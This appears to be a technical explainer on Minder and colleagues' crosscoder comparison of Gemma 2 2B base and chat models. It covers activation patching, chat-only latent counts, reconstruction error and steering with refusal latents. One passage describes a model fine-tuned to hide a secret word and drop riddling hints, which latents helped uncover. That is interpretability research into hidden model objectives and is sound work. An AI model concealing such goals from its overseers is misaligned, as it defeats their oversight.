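Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents in their crosscoders affect what the chat version of Gemma 2 2B writes. They used activation patching, adding latents to the base model's activations partway through a run, and measured how much closer this brought the next-token predictions to the chat model's.

### The patching experiment

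The patch goes in at layer 13, where the crosscoders read both models. The researchers take the base model's activation vector h for a token, choose a set of latents S, and add each one's contribution to the chat model:

h_S = h + Σ fⱼd′ⱼ, summed over the latents in S

Here fⱼ is the latent's activation and d′ⱼ its chat direction. They then run the chat model's remaining twelve layers on the patched vector, which gives a hybrid of the base model's early layers, a chosen set of latents and the chat model's late layers.

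They compare the hybrid with the real chat model using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose the chat model gives one word a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, while the hybrid gives each 50 percent. The divergence of the hybrid from the chat model is then about 0.51, using natural logarithms.

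The test used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and responses written by the chat model. The researchers averaged the divergence over whole responses and over the second to tenth tokens of each response. The gap between the models is more than three times as large on those nine tokens as over whole responses, which agrees with earlier work on where chat tuning has its effect.

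Three baselines help to interpret the results:

| Patch | Vector passed to the chat model's later layers |
|---|---|
| None | the base activation |
| All | the chat reconstruction plus the base model's reconstruction error |
| Error | the base reconstruction plus the chat model's reconstruction error |

The difference between the two models' activations is the difference between their reconstructions plus the difference between their errors. "All" supplies the first part and "Error" supplies the second, so the two together would give exactly the chat activation.

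Because every version uses the chat model's late layers, the experiment covers only the behaviour that depends on changes up to layer 13.

### One gap and two very different counts

Patching in all the latents closes 59 percent of the gap over full responses and 78 percent over the early tokens. The two crosscoders give almost identical figures, although the L1 crosscoder has 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder has 134.

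The earlier shrinkage example shows how this can happen. A BatchTopK crosscoder can store the concept with a chat norm of 1.0 and a base norm of 0.3, while an L1 crosscoder with a heavy penalty stores it with norms of 0.7 and 0. Replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction adds 0.7 of the concept in both cases, so the effect on the predictions is the same. However, only the L1 latent counts as chat-only.

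Latent Decoupling has a similar effect. For a decoupled pair, the full patch adds the concept once and removes it once, so the predictions don't change, but the chat-only count is one higher.

The number of chat-only latents therefore doesn't measure how much tuning changed the model. Two dictionaries can capture about the same change in behaviour but divide it among their latents differently, so a model pair with twice as many chat-only latents as another has not necessarily changed twice as much.

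### Ranking latents by their effect

A count could still be useful if the counted latents are the ones that matter most. To test this, the researchers reused the matched sets of 3,176 latents per crosscoder from their comparison of ratio cut-offs. They ranked each set once by relative norm difference and once by Latent Scaling (the sum of a latent's ranks on the error and reconstruction ratios). Then they patched in the top and bottom halves of each ranking separately.

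Ranking latents by norm separates the important ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the top half closes 50 percent of the early-token gap and the bottom half closes 6 percent. It does not in the L1 crosscoder, where the two halves do about equally well over full responses and the bottom half does better on the early tokens. Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling does separate the important ones, and the top half then nearly matches the BatchTopK result.

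The L1 latents that Minder and colleagues could interpret show the problem in individual cases. All five of those they list are in the bottom half by relative norm difference:

| What the L1 latent responds to | Rank by norm difference, of 3,176 | Rank by error ratio | Rank by reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that need clarifying | 3,143 | 54 | 159 |
| Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 2,598 | 36 | 91 |
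| Questions about Gemma itself | 2,686 | 62 | 135 |
| Broad, conceptual questions | 2,558 | 84 | 123 |
| Complex ethical questions | 1,963 | 404 | 901 |

The researchers probably found most of these by looking among latents with low ratios, so the good ranks in the last two columns are not surprising. The norm ranks are more informative, because someone who studied only the L1 latents with the shortest base directions relative to their chat directions would have missed all five.

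The BatchTopK result is better evidence for the ordering of the latents than for the figure of 134. Only 134 of the 3,176 latents in that test pass the 0.9 cut-off, so they make up at most about 8 percent of the top half, and the test doesn't show that the effect is concentrated in them.

Part of the contrast between the halves may also come from the patch itself. As printed, the formula adds a latent's full chat direction to a base activation that may already contain some of the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. The patch moves the activation from 0.5 too low to 0.5 too high, so the error stays the same size. For a concept with a base strength of 0.1, the error falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Latents further down the norm ranking have longer base directions, so they would do worse in this test even if tuning had changed them in ways that matter.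 Adding only the difference between the chat and base decoder directions would avoid this.

The L1 results do not depend on the particular conversations, as the researchers saw the same pattern when they repeated the tests on 700,000 tokens from the chat dataset used in training. Other models had written those responses, so they were less typical of Gemma, but the larger sample made the estimates more precise.

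### The reconstruction error

For both crosscoders, the "Error" patch closes slightly more of the gap over full responses than the "All" patch does. The part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct therefore accounts for at least as much of this behavioural difference as the part it reconstructs. The BatchTopK crosscoder explains 87.6 percent of the variance, so a dictionary can describe most of an activation and still miss much of what differs between two models.

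The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, which is possible because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. If two patches each supplied half of the same change, each alone would halve the difference and cut the divergence to about a quarter, closing about 75 percent of the gap. A patch that closes 59 percent of the gap therefore does not necessarily supply 59 percent of the change.

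On the early tokens the order reverses, and the error patch does more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues conclude that their crosscoders are good at capturing the behaviour that sets up a response but weaker on the longer text that follows. A count from these crosscoders would then be more complete for concepts that affect the opening words, such as "this request should be refused", than for whatever shapes the style and content of later sentences.

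The error could contain many new concepts, a few large ones, or shared concepts that tuning strengthened. Neither a stricter cut-off nor a better test for false latents would add the missing concepts to the count. Minder and colleagues list the information left in the error as a key limitation of their work.

### Patching template tokens alone

Because many chat-only latents activate mainly on template tokens, the researchers also tried a patch that uses no dictionary. They gave the hybrid the chat model's full activation on template tokens and the base model's activation on all others.

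The template patch left a divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens, as good as or slightly better than patching in the better half of the ranked latents. The early-token average starts at the second token because the model predicts the first response token from the last template token. The patch supplies the true chat activation there, so the divergence on the first response token is almost zero by construction.

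Swapping whole activations at a few template tokens thus does about as well as adding 1,588 latents wherever they are active. Much of the change in behaviour passes through these tokens, presumably because later layers attend to them when the model writes the response. The better half of the latents may therefore get much of their effect from a small number of tokens. Tuning may still have added many concepts, since one template token can carry many at once. Swapping the template tokens did not close a substantial part of the gap, so the chat model's activations on other tokens matter too.

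### Interpretability scores

Minder and colleagues also measured how well a language model can describe each latent. They gave Llama 3.3 70B ten text examples from each third of the latent's activation range and asked for a description. They scored the description by how well it distinguished new examples that activated the latent from examples that did not. They chose inactive examples similar in meaning to the active ones, which makes the test harder than the usual one with random text. For example, the vague description "questions about cooking" would pass against random web pages but fail against other cooking questions.

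In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling scored much lower than the rest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same across all 3,176 latents in the matched set. Latents barely affected by either artefact scored similarly in both crosscoders.

The L1 scores further support Latent Scaling because they come from a separate procedure that uses only text and activations. The BatchTopK scores, however, show that interpretability is a poor guide to importance. The bottom half of those latents by norm difference was about as easy to describe as the top half, but it closed 6 percent of the early-token gap, while the top half closed 50 percent.

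### Steering with single latents

To study individual latents, the researchers looked at text from five bands of activation strength, guessed what the latent represented, and wrote new prompts to test the guess. One latent reached 82 when the prompt requested a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 for a super short one, and 0 for a one-sentence one. Another reached 52 on a question about the current price of gold and 0 on a question about what determines the price. This fits a latent that represents information the model cannot access, and rules out one that simply responds to the topic of gold.

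Two refusal latents are just as selective. One, for harmful instructions, reached 76 on a question about building a bomb and 0 on a hostile remark about French people. The other, for stereotypes, reached 48 on almost the same remark and 0 on the bomb question.

The researchers then checked that these two latents affect the output by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the chat model's activations and reading what it writes. They added

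highest observed activation × α × chat direction

at layer 13, on the tokens of the prompt only, where α sets the strength. The prompt was a harmless question about how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent at α = 1, the model declined to give instructions and mentioned the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype latent at α = 5, it warned about harmful generalisations about groups of people. In both cases it went on to describe how cheese is made.

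The two latents produced different reasons for hesitating, which is good evidence that they represent different things. However, α = 5 is five times the strongest activation the researchers observed, so the second result shows only what the direction does far above its normal strength. Steering the chat model also cannot show that the base model lacks the concept. That would require comparing the two models' activations, as in Latent Scaling, or steering the base model with the same direction.

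*Delta-Crosscoder* adds and subtracts latents to steer models whose fine-tuning is known. In one case, researchers had trained a model to play a guessing game around the secret word "gold". Of the two latents that stood out, adding one made the model more cautious, and adding the other made it answer unrelated prompts with riddles and indirect hints. Subtracting them suppressed both effects. Steering did not make the model reveal the word, but the texts on which the second latent was most active contained it, often in riddles about wedding rings or precious metals. The researchers could therefore check this latent against the known secret word, and its usefulness did not depend on how many other latents passed a cut-off.

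### Single latents and totals

A claim about a single latent is easier to defend than a total because it depends on fewer judgments. To show that the chat model has a latent for false statements by the user, researchers need to examine only one direction, which they can test on new prompts, measure in the base model and steer with. A total requires them to classify every latent in the dictionary correctly, and a small error rate among the many shared latents can produce more false chat-only latents than there are real ones. If a test wrongly marked 1 percent of the 62,373 shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder as chat-only, it would add about 620 false latents to a class of 134.

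Some individual findings also hold when a different sparsity rule changes the total count 24-fold. Both Gemma crosscoders have a chat-only latent for questions beyond the model's knowledge, and one that is strongly active on questions about Gemma itself. The two crosscoders share their training text and language models, so they are not fully independent, and similar descriptions do not prove that the directions match. Comparing the decoder directions would check this with little compute.

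Tests of single latents have their own selection problem, because researchers choose which latents to test. Jiralerspong and Bricken steer with the latents whose descriptions suggest a difference in behaviour. This is sensible when looking for such differences, but the success rate among those latents would not apply to the rest of the dictionary, so multiplying it by the number of exclusive latents would not give a corrected count.
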